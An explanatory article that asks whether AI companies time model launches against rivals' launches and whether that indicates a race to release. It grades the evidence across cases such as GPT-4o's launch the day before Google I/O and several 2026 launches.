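# Do AI companies time model launches against each other, and is that evidence of a race to release?

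## What is launch counter-programming, and what could it be evidence of?

Launch counter-programming means choosing when to announce or release something because of a rival's launch or event. The word comes from television. Merriam-Webster's *counterprogramming*, which dates the first known use to about 1966, describes networks scheduling programmes to draw viewers away from whatever competitors show at the same time. The best-known case among AI companies is OpenAI's presentation of its model GPT-4o on 13 May 2024, one day before Google's developer conference, Google I/O. Other launches have been even closer together. On 22 September 2026, OpenAI released two models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, within hours of a release by its competitor Anthropic, as Gulf News reported in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Sol and Luna as Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5*.

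Release racing means releasing earlier or more often than a company otherwise would because of what its rivals have released or what it expects them to release. Observers tend to read counter-programmed launch dates as signs of a race, but either can occur without the other. A company with a finished product can counter-program by choosing Monday over Thursday without racing, and it can race for years without ever sharing a launch date with a rival. The competing explanation for a release date is research readiness, meaning that the developer releases the model because it has trained it, tested it to its own standard and can serve it to users. The question matters most for frontier models, which are at or near the highest general capability available when they are released.

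### From training to the public

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* divides the making of a model into stages that often overlap. Developers collect and clean data. They then pre-train the model on billions or trillions of examples, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In post-training, they refine this base model with further examples and with rewards for good answers, alternating between training and tests until the results meet their specifications. They build the model into a usable system, with a chat interface, filters and web access, and finally deploy it to their own staff or to outside users.

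Once a pre-training run has begun, a company has little control over its length unless it stops early and accepts a weaker model. It has more control over post-training, which ends when the model meets specifications the company wrote, so the company partly decides when a model is ready. Under pressure, it could call a model finished a month sooner by accepting a lower score or a shorter round of tests, and outsiders would be unable to tell this from development that had gone well.

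Safety tests can push a launch date back against the company's wishes. In August 2026, Axios reported in *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* that OpenAI could not rule out "critical" hacking ability in its coming flagship, GPT-6 Astra, and had expanded its testing and paused internal work that fell short of stricter security rules. In *Path to Astra*, OpenAI said it had stopped certain training, some of it for Astra, for two weeks after a security incident involving the model-hosting company Hugging Face, and that it needed stronger protections against misuse before release. In another post, it said a significant number of workloads were waiting to move to better-secured systems. The company's safety overview for Astra adds two hurdles: an alignment evaluation that can block internal use, and jailbreak testing, in which staff and outsiders tried to talk the model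 past its safeguards. These are OpenAI's own accounts, and it has an interest in looking careful. Still, it announced the delay publicly during a summer crowded with rival models, which suggests that it did not fully control the release date.

The company next needs enough computers to serve a model that millions of people will query. The Chinese business site 钛媒体, in *模型发布当天就过时*, relayed a launch note from early September 2026 in which OpenAI said that an entirely new system was running in production for the first time and that its team was gathering computing power to expand capacity. A company can, within limits, move machines from one product to another, or it can begin with few users.

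Government permission may also affect launch dates. Platformer's July 2026 column *OpenAI's big launch — and bigger departure* claimed that the only important question about a new model had lately been whether the Trump administration would let anyone use it. That is an exaggeration, but it has some basis. According to the newsletter codingwithroby, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June, and the US government imposed export controls on it on 12 June, after Amazon researchers found a way around its cybersecurity safeguards. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everybody until the controls were lifted on 30 June. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 then both opened to users on Thursday 9 July. Government permission may have influenced that date, alongside anything the two companies thought about each other.

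People use "launch" for any of three events: an announcement, when the company shows the model; a limited preview, when selected users get access; and general availability, when all customers do. These events can be weeks apart. On the day OpenAI announced GPT-4o, some paying customers received its text and image features, while the new voice mode was to follow "in the coming weeks", as Metz and Ghaffary (2024) reported in *OpenAI debuts a speedier model for powering ChatGPT and more free features*. GPT-6 Astra went first to a limited set of organisations and was due to reach ordinary paying customers within days, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

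A company can schedule an announcement more freely than a preview or general availability, down to the hour, because an announcement needs little more than a working demonstration and a livestream. A preview needs a model that has passed its tests and enough computing capacity for a small group of users, while general availability requires all the launch work to be finished. A company can postpone any of these events at will, but it can't schedule them earlier than the unfinished work allows unless it lowers its standards.

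### Hours, weeks and months

A rival can affect timing on three margins, and each calls for different evidence.

When a company moves a launch by only hours or days, the product is ready on either date. The company may have a held-back model, one that it has trained and uses internally but has not released. Customers get the same model on Tuesday that they would have got on Friday. The best evidence of such a move would be a scheduled launch date that the company changed after hearing of a rival's plans. A weaker sign would be launching close to rivals more often than the chance baseline, the number of coinciding launches expected if companies chose their dates independently.

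To time a launch against a rival's, a company must know or guess the rival's date. This is easy for a conference, because the organiser publishes the date well in advance. For a surprise launch it depends on leaks. Axios' *We're waiting for AI models like they're Taylor Swift albums* traces how a post by a known leaker passes to accounts with six-figure followings and then to investors and executives. According to one such rumour, Anthropic was trying out a successor to Fable 5 on some accounts, and Anthropic did release Fable 5.1 on 1 September 2026. But the rumours are often unreliable, and some people resorted to numerology to guess the date of Astra. A launch within hours of a rival's surprise launch therefore suggests that the company had a good leak, had a product it could release almost at once, or was lucky.

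A company may bring a release forward by days or weeks because of a rival. Showing that this happened requires the original planned date, which outsiders seldom have, and some sign that the rival caused the change, since a release can also come early when tests finish ahead of schedule. Evidence that the company skipped or shortened planned work would be much stronger, because finishing tests early gives no reason to do that.

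Over months or years, the company raises its release cadence, which is how often it releases models. The evidence is a series of gaps between launch days, which are days on which a company releases one or more models (several variants released together count once). The gaps have to be measured for one company at a time, because adding more companies can shorten the average gap even if none of them speeds up. The Chinese outlet 新智元, in *平均6天一个新旗舰！大模型更新快到人类跟不上了* (2026), counted 14 flagship models from OpenAI and Anthropic in the first 265 days of 2026, or one every 19 days. Adding at least 28 from ten Chinese developers brought the figure to about one every six days. The newsletter writer Segreto (2026) reports in *The Release Clock* that the average gap across the industry shrank from 29 days in 2024 to 8 in the first half of 2026, but he attributes much of the change to more laboratories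 entering.

Some individual companies have also sped up, though not by every measure. Segreto puts Anthropic's average gap between releases at 116 days in 2024, 55 in 2025 and 29 in 2026. The journalist Mark Sullivan (2026), in *لماذا تتوالى إصدارات نماذج الذكاء الاصطناعي؟*, counts only flagship models and finds that Anthropic's gap fell from 46 days in the first half of 2026 to 26 days since then, while OpenAI's rose from 46 to 51. Sullivan also observes that many of these releases repackage an earlier flagship at a lower price, and that the gap between wholly new flagships hardly changed during the year at either company.

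A shorter gap between releases could also have several causes. Arun Chandrasekaran, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, told Sullivan that laboratories time releases to keep market share, win corporate customers or shape investors' expectations. The laboratories themselves point to AI systems that now do part of the research. Faster releases would count as release racing only if they followed rivals' moves, and better tools could equally explain a steady decline in the gap over three years.

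### One date, several explanations

A company can respond to a rival's launch on the same day only if it already has something to show. A same-day launch is therefore evidence that the date was flexible and that the product was nearly finished. People who attribute launch timing to rivalry can cite it, as can those who attribute it to readiness.

Suppose two invented companies, Alder and Birch, both release models on Tuesday 10 March, Alder in the morning and Birch in the afternoon. The next day's news coverage would be the same under each of three explanations. Birch may have finished its model on 20 February, planned to release it on 24 March, and moved the date forward after learning of Alder's plan. Or it may have completed its last tests on 9 March and released the next day, as it had intended since January, regardless of Alder. More worryingly, Birch may have still had two weeks of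 testing to do and skipped them.

A shared launch date can be evidence against independent scheduling, but it can't by itself show that either company hurried. If Birch had picked its date blindly from the 20 or so working days in a month, it would have had a 1 in 20 chance of matching Alder's. If it was determined to share the date and able to do so, the chance was close to 1. The match therefore favours a deliberate choice over a blind one by up to 20 to 1, and by less after accounting for how many pairs of launches could have produced a coincidence. But it doesn't help us tell whether Birch moved the launch of a finished model or cut its tests short, because either would put the launch on 10 March with the same probability.

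If anything, moving a release by a day or two suggests that the company had time to spare. A company that shipped every model as soon as it was ready would have no finished model to hold back and no release date to choose. This inference is weaker for announcements, because a company can announce a model weeks before it is generally available. A company might also hold back a finished model because it is competing hard and wants to be ready to respond to a rival's launch.

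Some launches coincide because of a shared cause other than rivalry or readiness. In the first week of September 2026, Anthropic released models on Tuesday, Meta and Google on Wednesday, and OpenAI on Thursday. *科技巨头密集更新AI模型，“模型疲劳”问题凸显* (IT之家, 2026) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told the American broadcaster CNBC that the recent quickening was partly due to everyone being back from the summer holidays. Companies also group launches around their own conferences. 新智元 reported that later that month, before OpenAI's developer conference, DevDay, Altman said this was the first time he could remember the company having too much to ship while preparing for a launch event.

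### Grades of evidence

Timing alone does not prove deliberate counter-programming, as a case from British television shows. In 2000 the quiz *Who Wants to Be a Millionaire?* showed its first million-pound win opposite the last episode of a popular BBC comedy, which led to accusations of counter-programming. According to Encyclopedia.pub, the regulator at the time, which could punish broadcasters for deliberately damaging a rival's ratings in this way, investigated and cleared the programme and its broadcaster.

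Evidence about why a company chose a date falls into four grades, from strongest to weakest:

- Grade A: internal documents and testimony. A planning calendar, a message between managers or a sworn statement can supply the old date, the new date and the reason for the change.
- Grade B: on-record statements. A named person at the company explains the timing in public. Altman's remark about the holidays belongs here. Such speakers have customers and investors to impress, so a denial of rivalry deserves as much caution as a boast about it.
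- Grade C: several anonymous sources. A news organisation vouches for people whose position and motives the reader cannot check. A single unnamed source earns this grade only if a document or some public trace supports it.
- Grade D: dates alone, together with whatever outsiders infer from them. The launches of 22 September 2026 stand here on the Gulf News account, which reports the timing and nothing about intent.

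An outsider's claim, however confident, does not raise a case above D. In 2024 a commentator told the business site Verdict that OpenAI was "deliberately running interference" against Google, then added, "One can only speculate why this is." A rival's employee is also an outsider. Business Insider reported that when Altman wrote that he did not think much about competitors, a Google engineer replied that it was "interesting how all your launches are timed with ours then", and later described this as banter. The engineer could see OpenAI's launch dates, but his job at Google gave him no view of how OpenAI had chosen them.

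A grade applies only to a claim about one margin. An internal message in which an executive moves a livestream by a day to spoil a competitor's conference would be grade A evidence of counter-programming. The same case could still be grade D evidence on whether the company also finished the model three weeks early, or skipped a test to do so.

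## What happened when OpenAI presented GPT-4o the day before Google I/O?

People who describe the GPT-4o launch as a race usually claim that OpenAI chose 13 May 2024 because Google's conference opened the next day, that it had planned a later release and brought it forward, and that it cut safety testing to make the date. The evidence for these claims is very uneven. Several anonymous insiders told reporters that OpenAI chose the date because of Google. The claim that OpenAI had planned a later release comes from plaintiffs suing the company. OpenAI staff admit that they had to compress the testing, but the company denies that it cut corners.

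### From Friday to Tuesday

In the weeks before the event, an unidentified chatbot appeared on a website that compares models, and it seemed about as good as GPT-4, then OpenAI's best. Altman hinted about it on X, and people guessed that OpenAI was about to launch GPT-5 or a search engine to compete with Google's. On Friday 10 May, as Metz and Ghaffary reported, OpenAI said it would launch neither for now, and Google's shares rose slightly on the news. Google then had a weekend to prepare for whatever OpenAI would show on Monday.

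On Monday, about half an hour before OpenAI's livestream, Google posted a video on X in which a person points a phone camera at a stage and asks Google's assistant, Gemini, what is happening. Gemini answers aloud that people seem to be setting up for a large event. Mann, in *Looks like Google tried to one-up OpenAI*, read the timing as an attempt to upstage OpenAI, and Google did not immediately respond to a request for comment. This is grade D evidence. Google had good reason to advertise its conference the day before it opened, whatever OpenAI was doing. But the video looks more like a response than a routine advertisement, because Google posted it so close to the livestream and it showed what OpenAI was about to demonstrate, a talking assistant that could see through a camera.

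Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, presented the livestream instead of Altman (Kahn, Goldman and Hays, 2024, *Before Mira Murati's surprise exit from OpenAI*). The "o" in GPT-4o stands for "omni", because a single model handles text, sound and images. In the demonstration, the model held spoken conversations, translated in real time and coached a researcher through an algebra problem. The sound often cut out, and after the algebra the model made a flirtatious-sounding remark about the researcher's outfit.

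On Tuesday, Google presented Gemini 1.5 Pro, which could take in a million tokens (words or pieces of words) at once. It also demonstrated Project Astra, an assistant that talks with users about what it sees through a phone camera or a pair of glasses. Google later released Astra as Gemini Live, according to BGR's *Will ChatGPT steal Google's thunder again ahead of I/O 2025?* (2025). In *GPT-4o My and Google I/O Day*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that Google had announced new versions of nearly all its AI products, plausibly including most of what OpenAI had shown. He could not tell which of the two companies had come out ahead that week.

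Much of what OpenAI showed on Monday was not yet available. It did release text and image features to some subscribers, along with a version for developers that was about twice as fast as its predecessor at half the price. The developer version impressed Zvi most, because people could try it at once. Free users were to move from the much older GPT-3.5 to limited use of GPT-4o, and to gain features previously limited to subscribers, such as web search and a memory for personal details.

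OpenAI had promised the new voice mode within a few weeks, and confusing announcements had led many users to expect it on launch day. By the summer the company had postponed the release until autumn to continue safety tests, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly "squeezed" through safety testing for GPT-4 Omni*. OpenAI had therefore shown its most striking feature at least four months before it planned to make it generally available. Google's Project Astra, the part of I/O that most resembled the voice mode, was also only a demonstration in May, so the public could use neither.

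### Did OpenAI choose the date because of Google?

The best evidence that OpenAI chose the date because of Google comes from Kahn and colleagues, who interviewed current and former OpenAI employees and other people familiar with the company for the magazine Fortune. These sources said OpenAI knew that Google would introduce a batch of AI features on 14 May and tease a model with abilities similar to GPT-4o's. They said OpenAI scheduled its own event for 13 May to draw attention away from those announcements and head off any suggestion that Google was pulling ahead.

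All the sources asked for anonymity because they feared breaching nondisclosure clauses, which makes this grade C evidence. People who worked on the launch were well placed to know that the deadline was fixed, but it is less clear how they knew the reason for it. The article identifies nobody who helped choose the date and quotes no messages about the choice. One source said that "everyone hated the process", and another described staff working more than 20 hours a day. People who have been through that may be quick to believe an unflattering explanation for the deadline.

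OpenAI denied the account and told Fortune that only its own safety and readiness processes determine its release timelines. That could be true of the voice mode, which OpenAI held back while it tested it further. But it doesn't explain why OpenAI held a livestream on that Monday, since the presentation didn't have to wait for the release.

A spring launch can also be explained without Google I/O. GPT-4 was more than a year old, and Anthropic, Google and the Canadian company Cohere had all recently released models that they said matched or beat it on some tests, so OpenAI needed a better flagship product. This is also a competitive motive, but it would have applied just as much in April or June. OpenAI's safety staff were already preparing for the launch in April, and by then they had tested an earlier version of GPT-4o, so a spring launch may well have been planned for some time.

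These explanations account for the choice of month much better than the choice of day. As with Alder and Birch, a day picked at random from a month's working days would have fallen just before Google's conference only about one time in 20. OpenAI may have had a defensive reason for going first, since a talking assistant shown on 15 May would have looked like a copy of Google's. But choosing the 13th for that reason would still be counter-programming. OpenAI probably did choose the day because of Google, although the public evidence comes from unnamed sources.

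### Did OpenAI cut safety testing to meet the date?

In the summer of 2024 the Washington Post reported on OpenAI's tests of GPT-4o, in an article the Sun Journal reprinted. The tests were part of OpenAI's preparedness protocol, which checks for catastrophic risks, such as whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon. OpenAI defined these risks as ones that could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage or severely harm or kill many people. GPT-4o was the company's first big chance to apply the protocol.

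Three people told the Post anonymously that some members of the safety team felt pressured to rush the tests to meet a May launch date set by OpenAI's leaders. Testers compressed the work into one week despite complaints from employees. OpenAI had invited staff to a party for the launch before the tests began. "We basically failed at the process," one of the three said. Many employees expected GPT-4o to pass but were dismayed that the company treated its new protocol as an afterthought.

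A member of the preparedness team, also anonymous but speaking as its representative, agreed that the team had a week for testing but said this was enough to complete the tests. He said that he had foreseen the time pressure in April and discussed it with company leaders, including Murati. They agreed that if the tests found anything alarming, OpenAI would instead launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that his team had already tested. A few weeks before the launch, the team began rehearsing so that it could start as soon as the final model arrived. It scheduled human evaluators in several cities, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars, and warned the internal board that reviews the results that it would have little time. He still said that the timing had been "squeezed" and that this was "just not the best way to do it".

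The fallback plan makes the party look less reckless. OpenAI had an already tested version in reserve, so it could send out invitations without assuming that the final model would pass. It had fixed the date but could still choose which model to launch. That is a defensible way to run a launch if the reviewers have enough time to notice problems, but the team had warned them to expect a rush.

OpenAI spokeswoman Lindsey Held said the company "didn't cut corners on our safety process", but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams. She said OpenAI had tested the model extensively, internally and with outsiders, and had initially held back some multimedia features to continue its safety work. She said the company would allow more time in future.

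Fortune's sources gave a harsher account, parts of which the Wall Street Journal had already reported. One told Kahn and colleagues that the teams had nine days for safety assessments. Staff pleaded with Murati for more time. She had sometimes delayed earlier launches at safety teams' request, but this time she said the timing could not change. By launch day, OpenAI had not entirely finished or verified the testing, although the safety team's preliminary view was that the model was safe to release.

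That last point conflicts with the preparedness representative's statement that his team had completed its tests. Both could be right if the team ran every test within the week and checked the results afterwards, or if the Fortune source meant a wider set of assessments. Nobody has published a schedule that would settle this.

OpenAI rated GPT-4o a "medium" risk for persuasion, meaning its ability to change people's beliefs or get them to do things. According to the Fortune source, a safety researcher found after the launch that the rating perhaps should have been "high", and OpenAI had said it would not release a model with a high risk in any category. OpenAI replied that the later, higher scores came from a flaw in the test method and did not reflect the model's real risk. If the researcher was right, the hurried tests missed a result that should have stopped the release; otherwise, the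 short schedule did no harm on this point.

Critics usually understate the case for a short round of tests. GPT-4o was faster and cheaper than its predecessor but not much more capable with text, and Zvi, who often writes about catastrophic risks from AI, thought the risk of catastrophe was minimal. He approved of releasing text, images and voice in stages, though he wanted OpenAI to be more open about its testing. An employee who expected the model to pass could have reasoned the same way. But the protocol was supposed to test such expectations, and a company that relaxes it whenever a model seems safe will learn little from it.

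There is good evidence that OpenAI squeezed its tests to fit a fixed date. Two news organisations reported it (grade C), and Held's on-record promise of more time partly supports them. The evidence that OpenAI skipped planned tests is much weaker, because it depends on one anonymous source whom the company contradicts.

The evidence linking the squeeze to Google is grade C at best. The Post attributed the date to OpenAI's leaders but gave no reason for their choice, so the link comes from the Fortune sources, who may include some of the same people. The representative also described a team waiting to start "the moment we have the model", which suggests that the final version arrived late in the schedule. If so, slow development contributed to the squeeze and would have done the same before any fixed date, whatever the reason for choosing it. Kahn and colleagues describe similar haste over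 OpenAI's next major model, o1. Their source attributed that haste largely to Altman's wish to impress investors.

### Did OpenAI bring the launch forward?

*Raine v. OpenAI Complaint*, by the lawyers Edelson, Wade-Scott, Scharg and colleagues (2025), alleges that OpenAI "had planned to release GPT-4o later that year", but that Altman moved the launch to 13 May after learning in spring 2024 that Google would unveil a new Gemini model on 14 May. It also alleges that OpenAI compressed months of planned safety evaluation into one week to meet the new date, and that Altman personally overruled staff who asked for more time to look for dangerous behaviour. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT, filed the lawsuit against OpenAI and Altman in San Francisco on 26 August 2025.

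If this is true, OpenAI brought GPT-4o's release forward, which matters more than which day it chose for a livestream. But the complaint gives little reason to believe it. The lawyers allege it "upon information and belief", a legal phrase for things that plaintiffs believe but do not know first-hand. They cite no document or witness for the original plan, and "later that year" could mean June or December. I would not expect the parents to have such evidence before OpenAI has to hand over its files, but the claim stays at grade D until someone produces it.

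The complaint also goes beyond the press reports it draws on. The lawyers cite "reports" for the single week of tests, but neither the Post nor Fortune wrote that OpenAI had planned months of them. Fortune's source said that Murati refused the extra time, while the lawyers say Altman did. Both may have refused. To show a pattern of haste, the lawyers quote William Saunders, a former OpenAI engineer who described safety work as "rushed and not very solid". Saunders had resigned in February 2024, so he can't have seen the final tests of GPT-4o. The lawyers also say that the launch led Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, to resign, but according to the Post he had been absent from the company since Altman returned as chief executive the previous November.

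The preparedness representative already knew in April that the schedule would be tight, so if OpenAI did bring the launch forward, it probably decided to do so several weeks before 13 May. The April preparations fit the allegation that Altman learned of Google's plans in the spring, but they fit equally well with a launch that OpenAI had always planned for May.

Proof of a rushed launch would not be enough to support the family's argument about testing. The week of testing that the Post described was for catastrophic risks, while the lawsuit is about how ChatGPT responds to a suicidal user. Edelson and colleagues cite figures that OpenAI published with GPT-5 in August 2025. GPT-4o had scored 100 per cent on refusing requests for self-harm instructions when testers asked a single question, but 73.5 per cent in longer conversations. The lawyers infer that OpenAI tested GPT-4o almost entirely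 with single questions before the launch. If so, it used the wrong kind of test, and more time would have helped only if staff had used it to design a better one.

Newspapers and later lawsuits have repeated the allegation without adding evidence. The Los Angeles Times (2025) reported it as a claim by the family. In Tech Justice Law Project's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026), another plaintiff alleges that Altman rushed GPT-4o to market under pressure from competitors and compressed months of testing into a week. Tech Justice Law Project lawyers also represent the Raines, so the complaint is not an independent source.

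OpenAI answered the Raine complaint in November 2025, arguing that ChatGPT had directed Adam to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times (MLex, *OpenAI answers US chatbot safety complaint from family of Adam Raine*, 2025). OpenAI and Altman entered a general denial and argued, among other defences, that ChatGPT had not caused the death and that Adam had misused it, according to the news aggregator Particle.news (*OpenAI Files Court Answer Denying ChatGPT Caused Teen's Suicide*). A general denial disputes every allegation in a complaint, including the one here about the launch date, without offering another version of events. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, called the filing "disturbing" (Claims Journal, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide*, 2025).

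In February 2026 a San Francisco judge granted a petition to coordinate 12 wrongful death suits against OpenAI and paused them until a trial judge took over, according to MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026). The Superior Court of California's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026) lists Raine among the coordinated cases. In the latest reported step, on 4 August 2026, Judge Ethan Schulman approved the lawyers who will lead the plaintiffs' side, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). If the litigation forces OpenAI to disclose internal records, a launch calendar from early 2024 could show whether the company ever planned a later launch.

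## Which other launches fell on or beside a rival's, and was it deliberate?

AI companies have launched products on or near a rival's launch date many times since 2023, and in most cases the timing is the only evidence that this was deliberate. The best-documented exception is 5 February 2026, when Anthropic reportedly launched 15 minutes earlier than planned and so came out just ahead of OpenAI. In July 2025, people at OpenAI and Google publicly explained why they had announced similar results two days apart, both citing the wishes of a mathematics contest's organisers.

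The table below lists twelve cases. The "second" company is the one that launched later, but observers sometimes suspect the first company of choosing its date because of the other's. For example, Google announced its chatbot Bard a day before a Microsoft event, so Microsoft is second even though observers suspect Google.

| Date | Launches | Gap | Second | Evidence of intent | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
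| 6–7 February 2023 | Google's Bard; Microsoft's new Bing | 1 day | Microsoft | Google had its own event on 8 February but did not wait for it | D |
| 14 March 2023 | OpenAI's GPT-4; Anthropic's Claude | Same day | Uncertain | Date only | D |
| 15 February 2024 | Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro; OpenAI's Sora | Hours | OpenAI | Date only | D |
| 5–20 December 2024 | OpenAI's series of 12 launches; Google's Gemini 2.0 | Overlapping | Google | Date only | D |
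| 20 January 2025 | DeepSeek-R1; Moonshot's Kimi k1.5 | Same day | Uncertain | Date only, shortly before Lunar New Year | D |
| 19–21 July 2025 | Mathematical Olympiad results from OpenAI and Google | 2 days | Google | Staff at both companies cited the organisers' wishes | B, for the contest's calendar |
| 5 February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6; GPT-5.3-Codex | About 15 minutes | OpenAI | Press report that Anthropic changed its launch time | C for the change, D for the reason |
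| 12 February 2026 | Gemini 3 Deep Think upgrade; GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark | Same day | Uncertain | Date only | D |
| 22 September 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5; GPT-6 Sol and Luna | Hours | OpenAI | Date only, during a price war | D |
| 7 October 2026 | OpenAI's Intelligent UI; Claude Haiku 5.5 | Same day | Uncertain | Date only | D |
| 9–10 November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2; general availability of Gemini 4 Carbon | 1 day | Google | Date only; Google had already promised wider access "soon" | D |
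| 17–18 November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol; Gemini 4 Neon | 1 day | Google | Date only | D |

### The launch that moved by 15 minutes

On Thursday 5 February 2026, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. According to StartupCafe's *„Cursa” pentru AI*, a Romanian report that credits TechCrunch, the two companies had planned to launch at the same time until Anthropic moved its launch by 15 minutes. ForkLog adds that Anthropic moved it earlier. The planned time was apparently 10 a.m. in California, since a commenter in a Hacker News thread started by meetpateltech that day remarked that Anthropic had released its model before 10.

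Accounts of the gap differ. IBM reported on its website that Anthropic launched first and OpenAI followed within an hour, while StartupCafe's headline put the launches a few minutes apart. A gap of 15 minutes fits both. Deep News' *AI Programming Battle Ignites as OpenAI and Anthropic Simultaneously Launch New Models* claimed that OpenAI timed its launch to coincide precisely with Anthropic's. Unless someone at OpenAI confirmed this, it is an outsider's inference.

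The report that Anthropic changed its launch time seems to come from one news organisation, and StartupCafe does not explain how TechCrunch knew. But a technology reporter could easily have known both launch times first-hand, because companies often brief journalists before a launch on condition that they publish nothing until a set hour. A reporter briefed by both companies would notice that the hours matched and would hear if one changed. The order of the launches also fits the report. This evidence is enough to give the claim a grade C.

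Anthropic had probably learned of OpenAI's plan and moved its launch from 10:00 to 9:45 to go first. This is an inference, but a fairly strong one. Unfinished work delays launches by days, and finishing early seldom makes a company launch 15 minutes sooner. The obvious reason for such a small change is that something else will happen at 10:00.

The Hacker News commenter also suggested that Anthropic rushed the release to avoid comparing its model with GPT-5.3-Codex. By the commenter's figures, Opus 4.6 scored 65.4 per cent on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of tasks done through typed commands, compared with 64.7 for OpenAI's previous coding model and 77.3 for its new one. Anthropic was comparing Opus 4.6 with the older GPT-5.2 when OpenAI launched, according to Constellation Research's *Anthropic launches Claude Opus 4.6, OpenAI rolls out GPT-5.3-Codex* (2026). But Anthropic would have had no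 published scores for the new model even if it had waited until 10:00. Launching early gave its model at most 15 extra minutes in the lead.

It is much less clear whether either company chose the day because of the other. The matching hour adds little evidence beyond the matching day, because technology launches often start at 10 a.m. Pacific time, as OpenAI's GPT-4o presentation had.

Both companies also had a reason to launch that week. OODA Loop's *OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex drops as Anthropic upgrades Claude* reports that they were about to show rival advertisements during the Super Bowl, the American football final, on Sunday 8 February. OpenAI had said in January that it would test advertising in ChatGPT, and Anthropic's advertisements presented Claude as an ad-free alternative. A company that has paid to reach an audience of that size will want its newest model out beforehand. If both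 companies wanted to launch that week and avoided Friday, they had four days to choose from, so two independent choices would have matched one time in four, compared with one in 20 if they had chosen from a whole month of working days.

Neither company could have put its launch together that morning. Anthropic released an upgrade to Claude in Excel and a preview of Claude in PowerPoint alongside its model. OpenAI introduced Frontier, a platform for businesses to build and manage AI agents, and had launched a desktop application for Codex a few days earlier. It also published a safety report, the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), which said the company was treating a launch as "High" risk in cybersecurity for the first time. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model reached that level but could not rule it out, so it turned on the corresponding safeguards.

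Paying ChatGPT users could use GPT-5.3-Codex immediately, but outside developers could not yet build it into their own products. A company in a hurry might launch without developer access, but so might one releasing a powerful model in stages. OpenAI attributed its speed to the model itself. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex* describes how researchers used early versions to find faults in the training run and support the deployment of later versions. Altman wrote on launch day that using the model had helped his staff ship it much faster. If he was right, that could explain why the model was finished by early February, but not why OpenAI planned to release it at the same hour as Anthropic.

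Anthropic therefore probably did move its launch to counter a rival's, but only by 15 minutes. This is weak evidence of a race to release, because the model was evidently ready.

OpenAI had another same-day launch a week later, on 12 February. It released a small, very fast coding model, described in OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark* (2026), on the day Google upgraded its reasoning system, Gemini 3 Deep Think. But Spark ran on chips from Cerebras, whose partnership with OpenAI had begun in January, and OpenAI offered it as an early preview to its highest-paying individual subscribers while Cerebras added capacity. Cerebras's schedule could have determined the date just as well as Google's could.

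### Two launches during a price war

Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September 2026, and OpenAI "followed shortly after" with GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, according to an AFP report in The Straits Times, *Anthropic, OpenAI release cheaper AI even as safety fears grow*. The heads of both companies had called for slower AI development days earlier. In Fortune's *What AI slowdown?*, Nolan and Forlini (2026) called the timing a sign of heated rivalry. Fortune published the article at 2 p.m. in New York (11 a.m. in San Francisco), so both companies' models were probably out by then.

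The products were close competitors. Anthropic said Opus 5.5 performed about as well as its flagship, Fable 5.1, and cost around 40 per cent less to run than Opus 5, released in July. OpenAI's two models were cheaper offshoots of GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI charged developers less than Anthropic did, and half the promotional price it had been charging for GPT-5.6. An economist told Nolan that the two companies were in a price war, releasing cheaper models and cutting prices on expensive ones.

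There is no evidence that OpenAI released two finished models as soon as Anthropic launched, or that it changed their prices at the last minute, though it could have done either. Same-day timing would be particularly useful in a price war, because the company that launches second can see its rival's prices before publishing its own. OpenAI attributed its lower prices to improvements in how it runs its models, and Anthropic gave a similar explanation for its own.

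Both companies also had ordinary reasons to launch in late September. OpenAI often follows a flagship model with cheaper versions, and it had released Astra 19 days earlier. It also had a developer conference coming up and, according to Altman, more to ship than usual. Anthropic expected to sell shares to the public within weeks and had reason to show investors a product that businesses could afford. These reasons can explain why both companies launched that month, and perhaps that week. The gap of a few hours still looks deliberate, but we can't rule out coincidence without a leaked schedule or a statement from someone involved.

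The match on 7 October is weaker because only Anthropic released a new model. Yicai's *一个抢入口一个拼低价，两大模型厂商同日上新* (2026) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had both brought out new products that day, and described OpenAI's as "GPT-6 and Intelligent UI". But OpenAI had already released GPT-6, and its new product was an interface that lets ChatGPT answer with interactive charts, buttons, forms and maps. Anthropic released Claude Haiku 5.5, a model for frequent and inexpensive tasks. For requests of up to 100,000 tokens, it cost developers 90 per cent less than the previous Haiku.

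So only Anthropic had a launch on 7 October. It had said on 22 September that Haiku 5.5 would follow "over the coming weeks", so OpenAI could have expected it in October, but that announcement didn't give a day. Yicai itself emphasised how different the products were, with OpenAI wanting people to start their tasks in ChatGPT and Anthropic wanting companies to run very large numbers of tasks cheaply. If OpenAI had wanted to spoil Haiku's launch, it would more likely have released a cheap model of its own.

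### Ten days in November 2026

Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all released new flagships between 9 and 18 November 2026. TecAdmin (2026), a site for system administrators, listed the dates from the companies' own pages. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and its restricted counterpart, Mythos 5.2, on the 9th. Google made Gemini 4 Carbon generally available on the 10th and followed it with Hydrogen on the 12th and Neon on the 18th. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol on the 17th. TecAdmin wrote that OpenAI had "answered" the others, which implies a motive that the dates alone don't establish.

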